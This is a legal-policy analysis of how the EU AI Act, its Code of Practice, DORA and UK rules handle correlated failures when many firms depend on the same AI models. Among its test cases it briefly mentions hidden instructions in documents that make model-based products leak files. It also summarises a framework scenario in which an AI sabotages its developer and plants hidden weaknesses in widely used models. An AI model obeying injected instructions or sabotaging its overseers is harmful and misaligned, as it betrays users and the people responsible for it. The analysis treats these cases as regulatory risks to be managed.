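The Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess the systemic risks of their services. It doesn't define "systemic risk", and these rules apply to a service because of how many users it has, regardless of how advanced its technology is. Palumbo notes that under the AI Act, by contrast, a highly capable model can pose systemic risk even with few customers.

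Palumbo nonetheless considers the two laws' notions of systemic risk similar. One sign is a recital of the AI Act about models built into very large platforms. If the platform complies with the Digital Services Act's rules on systemic risk, the AI Act's corresponding duties are generally presumed to be met. Palumbo adds that "systemic" can mean either that a risk comes from a large technical system or that it threatens a whole social system, and argues that both laws cover both meanings. A failure that left a region's hospitals without triage software would be systemic in the second sense even if its cause were trivial. But to count under the AI Act, the risk must also be specific to high-impact capabilities.

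### Four test cases

Suppose every model involved is above the computing threshold and therefore already in the regulated class.

- A hosted model goes down for a day. Banks can't screen payments, and hospitals lose their triage software.
- A model underrates people with irregular incomes, and forty lenders whose credit tools run on it turn such people down for two years.
- A hidden instruction in a document can make every product built on a model leak the files it has access to.
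- Two providers trained their models on the same faulty medical records. Both models underrate the same symptoms, at hospitals that had deliberately chosen different suppliers.

In each case, the question is whether the provider's duty to assess systemic risks covers the failure.

### The broad reading

The case for counting correlated failures as systemic risk relies heavily on the Act's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain the law. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles but don't let them override the articles' wording.

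*Recital 110*, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, includes major accidents and "disruptions of critical sectors" among its examples of systemic risk. It states that these risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach, and that reliability, fairness and security influence them. These three factors correspond closely to the outage, the lending error and the hidden instruction. The recital ends with the risk of a chain reaction that could affect an entire city or field of activity.

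The recital leaves room for doubt, because a factor that influences systemic risks isn't necessarily a systemic risk itself. Poor reliability might matter only because it makes some danger from frontier models worse. The chain reaction comes at the end of a list of concerns identified by "international approaches", and most of those concerns involve dangers such as weapons development, hacking and loss of control.

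The structure of the Act provides a better argument that systemic risk is not limited to risks specific to frontier capabilities. Article 51 and Annex XIII appear to let the Commission designate a very popular model for its impact on the market, even if the model lacks frontier capabilities. The provider must then assess the model's systemic risks. If only risks specific to frontier capabilities counted, the provider would have nothing to assess, and courts usually avoid interpretations that leave part of a law without effect.

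This argument is again an inference from the text, not an official position. One possible objection is that designation may be meant for models that match the most capable models while using less computation, with the number of users only as supporting evidence. The Commission's power would then still have some purpose. But this reading fits poorly with the word "or" in "capabilities or an impact", which seems to make impact a separate ground for designation.

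### The narrow reading

One argument against including correlated failures is that the definition covers only risks specific to frontier capabilities, and it is hard to call these failures specific to such capabilities when they can happen without them. A widely used but mediocre model could go down and stop work at hospitals and banks. It could also misjudge loan applicants at forty lenders, as simple scoring software could have done decades ago.

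Röttger and colleagues come to the same factual conclusion, although they want regulators to take reach into account. They argue that any reasonably capable language model can have biases, which become a danger to society once enough people use the model. They consider such risks less severe than those from frontier capabilities, because reach alone "does not plausibly cause catastrophes". But they studied models that gradually shape what people believe, so their judgement does not extend to an outage at hospitals.

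*Recital 111* supports both the narrow and the broad reading in a single sentence. It begins with the premise that "systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities", which favours the narrow reading. It then gives two grounds for considering a model systemically risky: high-impact capabilities, or "significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". The second ground makes little sense unless reach can matter without frontier capabilities.

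In July 2025, the experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter in the Code of Practice, the voluntary code for model providers, took the narrow view. In a statement included with the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, they called the link to frontier capabilities the "core component" of the Act's definition. They had drafted the chapter on the assumption that only about five to fifteen providers would be subject to these duties. They feared that the computing threshold would soon catch hundreds of models, many no longer among the most advanced.

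Their view deserves weight because they had spent nine months on the subject. But they wrote the Code rather than the Act, so their view is poor evidence of what the legislators meant. They also asked the Commission to state clearly that the duties apply only to risks specific to frontier models, which suggests that not everyone agreed on this.

The narrow reading also goes too far if it counts a risk only when less capable models could not pose it at all. That would exclude some of Recital 110's own examples, which include the spread of false or discriminatory content, because much weaker models can produce plenty of both. A more sensible test is whether frontier capabilities make the risk considerably more likely or more harmful. This test is a compromise between the wording and the examples, and it doesn't appear in the Act.

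### Does capability produce reach?

A supporter of the broad reading could reply that the model gained its reach through its capabilities. Hospitals would not rely on a mediocre model for triage, so the outage did so much damage only because the model was good.

Market data partly support this. Buyers on the marketplace OpenRouter switch quickly to newer model versions, which suggests that they look for quality. But cheap models with downloadable weights are also popular there, so low prices attract users too.

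Even where a model is popular because of its capabilities, the risk of a failure shared across its users may not be specific to those capabilities. Similarly, if a car sells well because of its comfortable seats and the brakes then fail in every car sold, the brake failure is not a risk specific to the seats.

The reply is stronger when a model's capability changes how deployers work. A hospital might keep its triage nurses while it uses a mediocre model, then let some of them go once a model is good enough to work alone. An outage would then do more harm because the model was so capable. One test is whether deployers would have given a clearly weaker model the same job with as little backup. Perhaps a hospital would not have let a weaker AI agent manage its beds by itself. But lenders almost certainly would have used a weaker model to score loan applications, since they relied on simple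 statistical models for decades.

A risk can stop meeting this test as ordinary models improve, because they can often do what only the best models could do a year or two earlier. Once an ordinary model can manage hospital beds, an outage is no longer a risk specific to the most advanced models, although by then many more hospitals may depend on such software.

### The cases under both readings

The table's narrow column uses the more moderate test, under which frontier capabilities must make the risk considerably more likely or more harmful. All entries are inferences from the Act's text.

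| | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| Outage at banks and hospitals | Probably covered, unless the fault lies outside the model's service | Usually not covered |
| Same credit error at forty lenders | Probably covered | Not covered |
| Weakness in every product built on a model | Covered | Covered if it exposes dangerous capabilities |
| Same error in two providers' models | Each model's error covered, but not the overlap | Usually not covered |

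The outage is harder to classify as a systemic risk than Recital 110 suggests. Many outages, like the one at Cloudflare, begin in a network or data centre, and a broken network is not a property of a model. "Model reliability" in the recital could mean that the service is available, but it more naturally means that the answers are dependable. Under the narrow reading, the outage counts only if the model's exceptional abilities led deployers to give up their backups.

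The lending error fits the broad reading because of the model's reach and the error's effect on fair treatment, but how well it fits depends on who is harmed. If the model underrates applicants of one ethnic origin, it clearly harms fundamental rights. Discrimination law does not protect people with irregular incomes as such, so if the model underrates them, the provider might have to consider the error's effect on the market or on society as a whole. The narrow reading excludes both cases because much simpler software can make the same mistake.

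The shared weakness is the most likely to qualify as a systemic risk under either reading. If hidden instructions make a model help with a sophisticated cyberattack, the harm depends on an ability that weaker models lack. A leak of office files is probably not specific to the most advanced models, because hidden instructions can mislead weaker models too. Recital 110 lists access to tools and "the potential to remove guardrails" among the factors that influence systemic risk.

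The error shared by two providers' models is the hardest to fit under the Act's definition of systemic risk. The definition refers to "models" in the plural, which might allow for a risk that several models create together. But Article 51 classifies models one at a time, and Röttger and colleagues also describe the Act as concerned with specific models. Each provider could find that its own model misjudges some patients and report a moderate risk, but neither would learn that a patient who sought a second opinion at another hospital got the same wrong answer.

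Kim and colleagues found that more accurate language models make more similar mistakes. If high capability itself made models err alike, some shared errors might be specific to frontier models, and even the narrow reading might cover that part of the overlap. But Jo's work on question difficulty leaves the pattern in doubt, and faulty medical records would mislead a weak model too.

On the whole, the narrow reading fits the words of the definition better, while the broad reading better explains the Commission's power to designate models for their impact. A court could accept both points by considering a model's reach when deciding whether to classify it as posing systemic risk, but requiring a link to capability for each risk its provider must assess. Most of the correlated failures in these cases would then fall outside the definition, even though the models that caused them were classified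 as posing systemic risk.

### What the Commission and the courts have settled

The European Commission's statements give some support to both readings. Its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, says that a model belongs in the class if it is among the most advanced "or if it has an equivalent impact". Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe systemic risks as specific to "the most advanced" models. That wording tends to support the narrow reading, but it comes from the background section and does not apply the definition to outages or shared errors.

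The guidelines are also not binding. They state that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, and the Court does not seem to have ruled on Article 3(65). The duties on model providers have applied only since August 2025, so disputes have had little time to reach the Court.

The EU's legislators amended the Act in July 2026 but appear to have left the definition of systemic risk unchanged. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the definition of a "safety component" and added definitions for smaller companies, but the Commission's updated text of Article 51 shows no changes. For now, the Commission's view matters most in practice, because it alone enforces these duties against model providers.

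## Whether the Act's duties on model providers reach correlated failures

The Commission can enforce only the duties that the AI Act creates, and a provider can often meet those duties without considering whether its customers might fail together. Suppose a provider sells access to a hosted model above the computing threshold. Forty hospitals use triage software built on the model, and forty lenders use it to score loan applications. The provider has signed the Code of Practice, so it must follow the ten commitments in the Code's safety chapter.

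### From Article 55 to the Code

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires such a provider to test the model, including by attacking it, and to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level. The provider must also report serious incidents and keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure.

The duty to assess and mitigate covers risks from a model's use as well as its development and sale, so the provider can't ignore the forty hospitals just because other firms wrote their software. But the duty is limited to systemic risks. On the narrow reading of that term, a systemic risk must be linked to frontier capabilities, which excludes most correlated failures. The reporting duty has no such limit, so a provider that was right to leave a risk out of its assessment may still have to report the harm when it happens.

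The Code's measures for the security duty deal with people who steal a model, leak it or get into it without permission, so they do not cover an outage caused by someone flooding the service with traffic.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the signatories of the Code of Practice, while Meta declined to sign, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. A provider that doesn't follow the Code must show the Commission that it complies with the Act in another adequate way. But following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance, according to *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. Under the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), providers remained responsible for systemic risks even where the Code had no measure for them. The final chapter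 omits that sentence, but the same conclusion follows from the Act, since a voluntary code can't cancel a legal duty.

### Making the list of risks

Measure 2.1 of the Code, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. None of the four is about shared dependence, although a cyberattack or loss of control could well make many deployers fail at once.

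A signatory must use a second process to identify any other systemic risk. It lists risks that might be systemic, examines their nature and sources, and decides which are systemic. When compiling the list, it must draw on the examples in Appendix 1, which include major accidents, discrimination, and risks to critical sectors and to economic security. The provider with forty hospitals and forty lenders therefore has to consider both groups at this stage.

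Much of the appendix's description of the nature and sources of risk also fits correlated failures. The possible sources it lists include unreliable performance, discriminatory bias, weak human oversight, and the number of business users and end-users, including people who use products built on the model. Under the appendix, a risk is more likely to be systemic if, for example, it grows with the model's reach, it can set off chain reactions, or a few events can do disproportionate damage.

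But these characteristics only contribute to the finding. The appendix separately lists three essential characteristics, taken from the Act's definition, and the first is that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. A provider that favours the narrow reading can therefore agree that an outage at forty hospitals would be fast, far-reaching and damaging, but still remove it from the list.

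One detail of the appendix doesn't fit the strictest version of that reading. One of the characteristics it lists as merely contributing is that the risk grows with capability or may emerge at the frontier. If only frontier models could pose a systemic risk, every systemic risk would have this characteristic, and there would be little point in listing it as optional. This is a small drafting point, and the chairs who oversaw the text took the narrow view, so it may not carry much weight in court.

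### Deciding what is acceptable

If the provider keeps the hospital outage on its list, it has to write scenarios and estimate the probability and severity of the harm. The Code allows these estimates to be as simple as a matrix with entries such as "unlikely" and "high".

The matrix's result depends on whether the provider enters the loss of triage software at one hospital or at all forty. A model outage makes the two about equally likely, but the loss at all forty is far more serious. The Code doesn't settle which event the provider should enter.

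Measure 4.1 then requires the signatory to define measurable risk tiers in terms of the model's capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not reached. Such tiers work reasonably well for weapons, where a tier might be the ability to help a novice make a known toxin, but they work badly for dependence. Two equally capable models would fall into the same tier even if four hospitals used one and four thousand used the other.

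Signatories may add other metrics to the tiers. For risks outside the four compulsory ones, they may also replace tiers with different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. The provider could therefore set a rule that no more than a quarter of a region's emergency departments may rely on its model without a tested backup, but nothing in the Code prompts it to do so.

If a risk is unacceptable, the provider has to reduce it before going ahead. The Code's examples of safety measures include filtering training data, checking the model's inputs and outputs, and training it to refuse some requests. These measures are meant to stop a model from doing something dangerous, so they don't help a hospital whose model has stopped working.

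Two other examples on the list could help. One is to extend access gradually. If the provider also released updates this way, a bad update might reach two hospitals rather than forty before anyone noticed. The other is to offer tools that help other firms reduce risk, which could include an easy way to return to the previous version. The list isn't exhaustive, so backup capacity would also count as a mitigation.

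The Code requires a provider to complete a new full assessment before releasing any deliberate change that would seriously undermine its case that its risks are acceptable. This rule would probably not have stopped the flattering version of GPT-4o, unless OpenAI had connected flattery with a risk it already tracked, such as manipulation. It also would not have stopped the server bugs that made Claude's answers worse in 2025, because nobody introduced them on purpose.

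### Monitoring and incident reports

Measure 3.5 requires providers to monitor a model's effects as well as its abilities after release. Suggested methods include collecting user feedback, providing incident report forms, and privacy-preserving analysis of logs. From such logs, the provider could learn that applicants with irregular incomes get low scores at all forty lenders. But the required monitoring only has to address risks that the provider has identified, so if it removed the lending error from its list, it has no duty under this measure to look for it.

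The duty to report serious incidents doesn't depend on that list. Under Commitment 9, the deadline for a first report runs from the moment the signatory learns that its model was involved:

- two days for a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights

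The word "irreversible" excludes most outages from the two-day deadline, though the deadline otherwise appears suited to correlated failures. If triage software stops at forty hospitals on Monday and works again on Tuesday, the disruption is serious but reversible. The provider would have to report the outage only if it led to something else on the list, such as a patient's death.

Even then, the provider could argue that its model wasn't "involved", because the model did nothing. The report has to include an analysis of the outputs that led to the incident, and a model that is offline produces no outputs. The drafters seem to have had wrong or dangerous answers in mind. The Code should probably be read to include deaths that a missing answer leads to, since it covers indirect causes, but the text leaves room for doubt.

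The main difficulty with wrong answers is finding out about them. A lender that discovers discrimination in its credit decisions may suspect its own data or its software vendor long before it suspects the model. The Code requires signatories to tell downstream firms and users where they can report incidents, but it can't make them report. If similar incidents occur close together, the signatory may cover them in one report. This would help the authorities see a common cause if the report names everyone affected.

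### What the Code leaves out

The Code requires signatories to describe how people use the model and, as far as they know, how other firms build it into their systems. Signatories don't have to record who depends on the model, such as which hospitals rely on it or whether those hospitals have a backup. The Act mostly requires information to go from providers to the firms that want to build on their models. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, providers must give these firms technical documentation. The triage vendor therefore learns about the model, but the provider may never learn that the vendor's customers are hospitals.

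The Code also has no rules on continuity of service, such as a minimum level of availability or a notice period before a provider retires a model. Withdrawal appears only as something a provider may have to do when a risk is unacceptable.

No one has to examine two providers' models together. The Code encourages signatories to share testing methods. It also lists interactions between AI models as a source of risk, but two models can underrate the same symptoms without interacting. A signatory must consider incidents with similar models, but only to judge the risk from its own model.

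The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises foundation models, is well placed to fill this gap because it receives every signatory's report on its model. Those reports contain at least five random samples from each relevant test, and the office can request more. However, to see which cases two models both get wrong, it would need their answers to the same questions. Outside researchers could make the same comparison, since the Code requires signatories to give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models.

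### An entry that disappeared

Earlier drafts of the Code came closer to addressing correlated failures. The first, which the European Commission published in November 2024, listed "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge" among the harms of persuasion and manipulation. That harm concerns what people come to believe, so it wouldn't have covered an applicant rejected by forty lenders. But the same draft required signatories to treat large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk.

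The second draft, which the European Commission published in December 2024, no longer mentioned homogenisation, but signatories were to consider single points of failure caused by "system-wide reliance on a small number of models". The draft kept discrimination on the compulsory list and gave the example of a model that passes discriminatory patterns on to many downstream systems, which is almost exactly the lending error. It also allowed signatories to define risk tiers by the expected scale and type of use.

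The third draft followed in March 2025. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, objected that the draft's main list of risks now excluded those that don't arise directly from high-impact capabilities. A joint letter from civil-society groups, which CDT (2025) also published, warned that if some risks became optional, providers could argue that they didn't have to tell downstream firms about the ones they hadn't selected.

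By July 2025 the text no longer mentioned reliance on a few models, and assessing discrimination was no longer compulsory. This is a real loss for the lending case, a risk that every signatory previously had to assess and may now drop. The loss for shared dependence is smaller than it looks, because the second draft only required signatories to *consider* it, and they still have to consider risks to critical sectors.

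The drafters don't seem to have explained the deletion. They may have thought that "critical sectors" already covered the point, or they may have read the Act narrowly. The second draft suggests another reason, because one of its criteria for the compulsory list was that a provider could assess the risk meaningfully at its own level. A provider knows how often its model fails, but not what share of a region's hospitals depend on that model or on a rival's model that fails in the same way.

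The Commission could still restore the entry without reopening the Code. In a note in the second draft, the AI Office suggested that the list of risks might fit better in official guidelines, since systemic risk has to mean the same thing for providers that don't sign the Code as for those that do.

### What providers' own frameworks cover

Each signatory must write a safety framework explaining how it manages systemic risk. The largest providers' published frameworks mostly keep to the compulsory risks. In their 2025 versions, OpenAI's covered biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, while Anthropic's focused on weapons and automated AI research. Google DeepMind's also covered manipulation and models that might resist human control. None of the three had a category for failures shared by many customers.

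OpenAI's framework required a tracked risk to be "net new", meaning roughly that it didn't exist before recent models. This is close to the narrow reading of the Act. Hospitals lost access to important software long before language models existed, so a model outage would fail that test however many hospitals it hit.

*Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, illustrates what a framework under the third draft might look like. It contains the same four risks that later became compulsory, with scenarios and limits for each. In one scenario, which comes very close to a correlated failure, an AI system sabotages the company that built it and plants hidden weaknesses in models used by businesses and governments that have automated most of their work. The scenario appears under loss of control, so the framework covers shared dependence when a hostile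 AI exploits it, but not when the cause is an accidental fault such as an oversized configuration file.

It is harder to know what the providers' reports on individual models contain. The AI Office receives them in full, but signatories have to publish summaries only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. A provider could have told the office a good deal about its hospital customers without the public knowing.

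### High-risk systems and their deployers

The Act has separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems, which include tools for credit scoring, emergency triage and hiring. These rules apply to the firm that supplies the finished system and to the deployer. They apply whether or not the underlying model has frontier capabilities, so the dispute over the narrow reading doesn't affect them.

Article 15 requires suppliers to make such systems accurate and as resilient to errors and faults as possible. It suggests technical redundancy, including backup plans, as one way to do this. This is the closest the Act comes to a duty of continuity, but each supplier considers only its own system. If triage vendors at forty hospitals all chose the same second model as their backup, each could show that it had a backup, but that model might fail when all forty hospitals switched to it at once.

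Article 26 requires deployers to monitor how the system works, to suspend its use if they suspect a serious risk and to assign people to oversee it. It doesn't require lenders to compare results with each other, although a small error may show up only in their combined results.

Under Article 73, suppliers report serious incidents to national authorities, which pass the reports on to the Commission. The article's two-day deadline also covers a "widespread infringement", one form of which is the same unlawful practice by the same operator in at least three member states at once. If one supplier's credit tool discriminated in Spain, France and Poland, the deadline would probably apply. If three suppliers built tools on the same model, each sold in only one of those countries, and the tools discriminated in the same way, the deadline probably wouldn't apply, even though applicants would be just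 as badly off.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments that took effect in July, moved the start of Articles 15 and 26 from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems. These include systems for credit assessment and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The amendments didn't postpone Article 73 itself, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define them start on the later dates, so it probably has no practical effect before then.

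Systems already in use when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The exemption may not last long for products built on hosted models. Providers usually retire a model version within a couple of years, and moving a credit tool to a new model could well count as a significant change.

The amendments also affect infrastructure, where only "safety components" are high-risk. A system that merely improves efficiency isn't a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. This is one of the few places where the Act classifies AI by the consequences of its failure, but the test seems to apply to each system separately. If two neighbouring grid operators can cover for each other, the failure of one operator's system might endanger nobody, even if both systems failing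 together could cause a blackout.

From the same date in 2027, suppliers of high-risk systems and their model providers must have a written agreement on the information, access and assistance the supplier needs to comply. The amendments let authorities fine firms without one. A triage vendor could use the agreement to demand warning of model retirements and known defects, to the extent that it can bargain with a company many times its size.

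### The Commission's powers and the problem of withdrawal

According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for testing, require corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that a provider can be fined just for refusing a request for information.

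Articles 90 to 93 of the Act govern how the Commission uses these powers. Article 90 lets a panel of independent scientists alert the Commission to a model that poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level. That wording doesn't mention frontier capabilities, so the panel could plausibly issue an alert about a model that too many hospitals depend on. Article 91 covers requests for information, which could include a list of the provider's customers by sector if the Commission needed one to judge compliance. Article 92 covers model testing.

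Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk only after testing has raised a serious and well-founded concern about a *systemic* risk. The Commission can probably find out how many hospitals rely on a model, but under the narrow reading it may not be able to order the provider to reduce the resulting risk.

There is little enforcement practice so far, and no public case seems to concern a failure shared by many deployers. The Commission opened an investigation into X's tool Grok in January 2026, but it concerned manipulated sexual images and was brought under the Digital Services Act rather than the AI Act (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Borak reported in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (2026) that the AI Office was expected to begin with problems common to all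 providers, such as safety and security.

Article 93 also allows the Commission to have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. If many users depend on the model, such an order could cause the failure that the law should prevent. Suppose the forty hospitals triage 8,000 patients a day. The model normally misjudges 2% of them, but a defect has raised this to 3%, or 80 extra patients a day. The hospitals need thirty days to install another model. If they lose the faulty one immediately, an understaffed group of nurses has to take over and misjudges 5% of patients.

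| | Extra patients misjudged per day | Over thirty days |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals keep the faulty model until the new one is ready | 80 | 2,400 |
| The provider withdraws the faulty model at once | 240 | 7,200 |

Immediate withdrawal does three times as much harm here. It would be the better choice only if the faulty model misjudged more than 5% of patients, because then the overstretched nurses would do better than the model. Immediate withdrawal might be better for the lenders, who can delay their decisions for a few weeks, so a single order for all users may be wrong for some of them.

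The Commission has options short of an abrupt withdrawal. It can first hold a formal dialogue with the provider and make any promises the provider offers binding, which could include a timetable for moving customers elsewhere. A restriction might also stop new sales while existing customers stay connected. But Article 93 prescribes no transition period, and without a map of who depends on the model, the Commission would have to guess how long one should be. As with Italy's order against DeepSeek, deployers would also keep using copies of open weights they had already downloaded.

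The threat of withdrawal is therefore least credible against the models that most organisations depend on. Bank supervisors face the same problem with banks that are too big to fail. A provider can escape the strongest sanction by becoming hard to replace, so it has little reason to help its customers prepare a backup.

### The four test cases

The table applies the Code as it stands to the four test cases. "May" means the provider has to consider the risk at first but can drop it under the narrow reading.

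| | Assess the risk beforehand? | Report it afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Day-long outage at banks and hospitals | May | Only if it leads to a death or other serious harm |
| Same credit error at forty lenders | May | Yes, if it breaches equality law |
| Hidden instruction that makes products leak files | Must, if it could enable large-scale cyberattacks; otherwise may | Yes, if the breach is serious |
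| Same error in two providers' models | Each its own model; nobody the overlap | Each separately, if patients suffer serious harm |

The provider's duties largely don't cover the outage. From late 2027, the rules on high-risk systems will give the hospitals some protection, because triage vendors will have to make their products resilient. The Act gives the banks less protection. Software that screens payments for fraud probably isn't high-risk, so whether the banks must have a backup depends on financial regulation.

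On the narrow reading, the provider can lawfully leave the credit error out of its assessment. If the error disadvantages an ethnic group, the provider has to report the incident within fifteen days of learning that its model was involved, but it may never learn this. It has no such duty if the error disadvantages people with irregular incomes, because equality law doesn't protect them as such. Their best hope is Article 15, which will require the vendor of each credit tool to meet a suitable level of accuracy. A single vendor supplying all forty lenders might then find the error, but forty separate vendors probably wouldn't.

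The provider's duties work best against the hidden instruction. Cyberattacks are on the compulsory list of risks, and the Code lists weak safeguards and access to tools as sources of risk. Providers also have five days to report a serious breach. A leak of ordinary office files fits these duties less well, but a provider already testing its model against attackers will probably look for such leaks too.

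In the case of the shared medical error, neither provider has to compare its model with the other's, and neither could do so properly without the other's cooperation. If patients are seriously harmed and both providers find out, the AI Office could receive two reports that models from different companies missed the same symptoms. An official would then have to notice the resemblance, though no rule requires anyone to look for it.

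## Laws that supervise shared suppliers

When a model outage stops banks from screening payments, the banks' own supervisors have more legal powers to respond than the AI Office does. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial firms since January 2025. Its duties depend on what a firm relies on, so they are the same whether the supplier's product is frontier AI or older technology.

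### What a bank has to do

DORA covers information and communication technology (ICT) services, which it defines broadly as digital and data services supplied through computer systems on an ongoing basis. A hosted model fits that definition, although the law never mentions foundation models. Open weights that a bank downloads for free and runs on its own machines probably don't, because there is no ongoing supply and often no supplier.

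Suppose ten banks run their fraud checks on one hosted model. The EU's DORA (text on EUR-Lex) requires each bank to keep a register of all its contracts for ICT services and to mark those that support a "critical or important function", roughly one whose failure would seriously harm the bank's finances, services or legal compliance. Screening payments would qualify, but summarising meetings usually would not. Supervisors can ask for the whole register.

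The register is an advance, but it has gaps. Its standard form sorts services into nineteen types, such as data analysis or software as a service, but has no type for AI models. A supervisor who compares the ten registers will see ten contracts with the same company, but may not learn whether the banks use the same model version. Banks also list the subcontractors behind important services on the form. If a bank buys its fraud software from a vendor, the model provider should therefore appear one line below the vendor, provided that the vendor has told the bank who the provider is.

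Before signing a contract for an important function, the bank must assess whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether the bank already relies on that supplier, or a closely connected one, for other important work. It must also consider whether long chains of subcontractors would stop it from monitoring the service. These checks cover only the bank's own contracts, so if each of the ten banks uses the model only for fraud checks and could replace it within a month, all ten can truthfully report no concentration problem.

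The contract must set performance targets, require the supplier to give notice of anything that might seriously affect the service, and provide a transition period during which the supplier keeps the service running while the bank moves elsewhere. No law of this kind protected Windsurf when it lost most of its direct access to Claude at short notice. However, these rules bind the bank, so a small bank still has to persuade a much larger supplier to accept the required terms.

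Each bank also needs a tested exit plan that names alternatives and covers the supplier's failure or a decline in quality. All ten banks may well name the same second model, as the triage vendors might. But one supervisor can read the plans of all the banks it oversees, and nobody can do this for the triage vendors.

A bank has to report a major incident to its supervisor, whatever the cause. Whether an incident is major depends on the number of clients affected, the length of the disruption, its geographical spread, lost data, the importance of the service and the cost. National authorities pass the details on to EU supervisors, so reports about one outage from several countries end up in the same place. Detailed rules under DORA also require a bank to add up its own small incidents if they share a root cause and recur within six months, but the rules don't combine small incidents at different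 banks.

DORA covers wrong answers from a model much less well. It defines an incident as an event that compromises the security of computer systems. A model that scores self-employed applicants too low doesn't compromise security, because the systems are working as designed. The exit plan's reference to declining quality helps only if the bank notices the decline. If faulty training data affected two banks as it did the two hospitals, their registers would list different suppliers, which would look like good diversification.

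### Which suppliers are critical

A bank can't tell from its own precautions how many of its rivals depend on the same supplier, so DORA adds direct oversight of suppliers that matter to the whole sector. Three EU authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, jointly choose these suppliers. They began by collecting the registers, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025).

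The authorities must consider how badly a large-scale failure of the supplier would disrupt financial services, how important its customers are to the financial system, how much they rely on it for important functions, whether directly or through a subcontractor, and how easily they could replace it.

On 18 November 2025 the European Supervisory Authorities named 19 companies as critical technology providers to the financial sector. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) describes them as large cloud companies, data-centre operators, network companies and suppliers of technology made for finance. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, Bloomberg and Orange among them. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*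 also lists Deutsche Telekom, Oracle and SAP.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral are not on that list, and no later list seems to have added a specialist model developer. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop foundation models, but they are on it mainly because of the computing they sell. Banks may still depend on the three missing developers. The registers used to compile the list date from the spring of 2025, and many banks use models through a cloud company or a software vendor.

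Buying access through a cloud company brings part of a model's supply under oversight. If a bank uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, its contract is with Amazon, and the overseer can examine how Amazon keeps that service running and manages its own suppliers. Anthropic, which trained the model and decides when to retire it, remains outside direct oversight. If the bank buys access from Anthropic instead, it still has to do everything described above, but no EU financial authority oversees the supplier. When the two routes run the model on different machines, one can fail while the other keeps working.

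Cecchetti and colleagues are more critical of DORA, writing in a footnote that it covers critical suppliers only for their cloud computing and doesn't address the systemic risks they create. The law's wording contradicts both points, at least for outages. DORA covers ICT services generally, its list of critical suppliers includes companies that run networks and data centres, and authorities have to assess the systemic impact of a large-scale failure. The footnote is more accurate about models that fail by giving similar wrong answers.

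Enforcement is the weak part of the oversight. An overseer can demand documents, inspect a supplier and recommend changes. If a supplier refuses to cooperate with an investigation, the overseer can fine it up to 1% of its average daily turnover per day for at most six months. For a company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion, that is up to €1 million a day and about €180 million in total, whereas the AI Act's maximum of 3% of annual turnover would be nearly €1.1 billion. The recommendations aren't binding, and a supplier may explain why it won't follow them. If the risk remains, national supervisors can, as a last resort, order banks to stop using the service, but they must give the banks time to move. Article 93 of the AI Act has no such transition period.

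### The British version

Britain has a similar regime for "critical third parties". It grew out of concerns about cloud computing, which a Bank of England committee had been monitoring since 2018 (HM Treasury, 2024). The rules took effect in January 2025 but applied to no suppliers for the next eighteen months, because they cover only those the Treasury has designated and it had not yet designated any, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*.

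The Treasury designated Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, effective 13 July 2026. According to the government's press release, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, oversight covers only the systemic services these companies provide to finance, and more designations may follow. So a model sold through one of their clouds is covered only if it is part of such a service.

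British regulators can make and enforce rules for the designated companies, which gives them more power over these suppliers than EU regulators have. The rules cover the suppliers' own supply chains, changes to their systems and the ending of a service. All three are ways that problems with a model can reach its users. Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026) reports that British and EU regulators signed an agreement in January 2026 to cooperate on overseeing these suppliers. Cooperation makes sense because mostly the same cloud companies appear on both lists.

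### Hospitals, power grids and everyone else

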